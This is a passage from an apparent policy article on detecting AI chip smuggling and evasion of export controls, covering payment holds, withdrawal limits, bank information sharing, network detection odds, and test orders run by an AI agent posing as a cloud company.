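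BIS seems to be some way from this kind of automation. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes the agency's technology as outdated, and proposes a website where companies would upload export documents for a language model to check. US Customs and Border Protection does use machine learning to look for anomalies in X-ray scans of cargo and vehicles. That could reveal a server in a crate labeled as something else, but smugglers have often changed the labels only after the chips left the US.

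### Holding a payment

Payment flags are useful only if they are quick, because fast payment systems move money in seconds and usually can't reverse the transfer. An automatic hold gives a person time to review a flagged payment. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours while they investigate.

The power is meant to protect customers who have been tricked into paying. A front company buying servers hasn't been tricked, so a bank would have to rely on its duties under money-laundering and sanctions law instead. A three-day hold would also do little to deter a smuggler who is prepared to wait weeks for delivery. It would help only if the bank used the time to ask the buyer's real customer for proof, or to warn the seller.

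Holds work much better against theft. The thieves took more than $150 million a minute from Binance. At that rate, a rule that paused withdrawals once they passed $300 million in an hour would have triggered after about two minutes, with some $6 billion still in place. Unlike a stablecoin freeze, the rule would also protect bitcoin and ether. But it would have to run on a system the hackers had not entered. It would also sometimes block honest customers' withdrawals during a panic, when they most want their money.

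### Who learns faster

A common worry is that evaders learn from every attempt, while privacy law prevents banks from learning from one another. Banks can share some information, but within limits. In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, but it is voluntary and doesn't extend to a server reseller or a bank in Hong Kong. Singapore has gone further with a platform called COSMIC, through which six large banks have shared details of suspicious customers since April 2024. It covers the misuse of companies, trade finance fraud and the financing of weapons programmes, so it could plausibly catch a chip smuggler's front company, but only if the company banks with one of the six.

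Aurora tested methods that let institutions analyse data together without showing one another their customers' names. Similar methods could be a partial solution here, letting server makers and distributors look for links between their buyers. The obstacle is more commercial than technical, since distributors don't like to show competitors who their customers are.

Evaders also have incomplete data to learn from. One network can pool the results of its own orders, but rival smugglers have little reason to share theirs. None of them can see honest customers' records, which screening tools are trained on. Nvidia knows the serial number of every chip it has sold, and BIS can demand records from American companies and make answers a condition of a licence. Evaders can only guess which of these records anyone has compared.

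Enforcers also need to find only one company in a network if they can trace its links to the rest. Suppose a network runs fifty front companies, each with a 2 per cent chance of discovery in a given month. Investigators then have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that month. If that company's records lead to the other forty-nine, the network is unlikely to last the year. If they lead nowhere, the agents register a replacement and lose almost nothing. The value of detection therefore depends more on shared records than on a slightly better screening tool.

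BIS could also copy the evaders' method and have an AI agent pose as a new cloud company. If two of 36 distributors would sell to it without proper checks, BIS could identify them in a few weeks of test orders and threaten to cut off their supply. Smugglers can run the same search, so BIS would have to repeat the tests often enough to find careless sellers before smugglers do.
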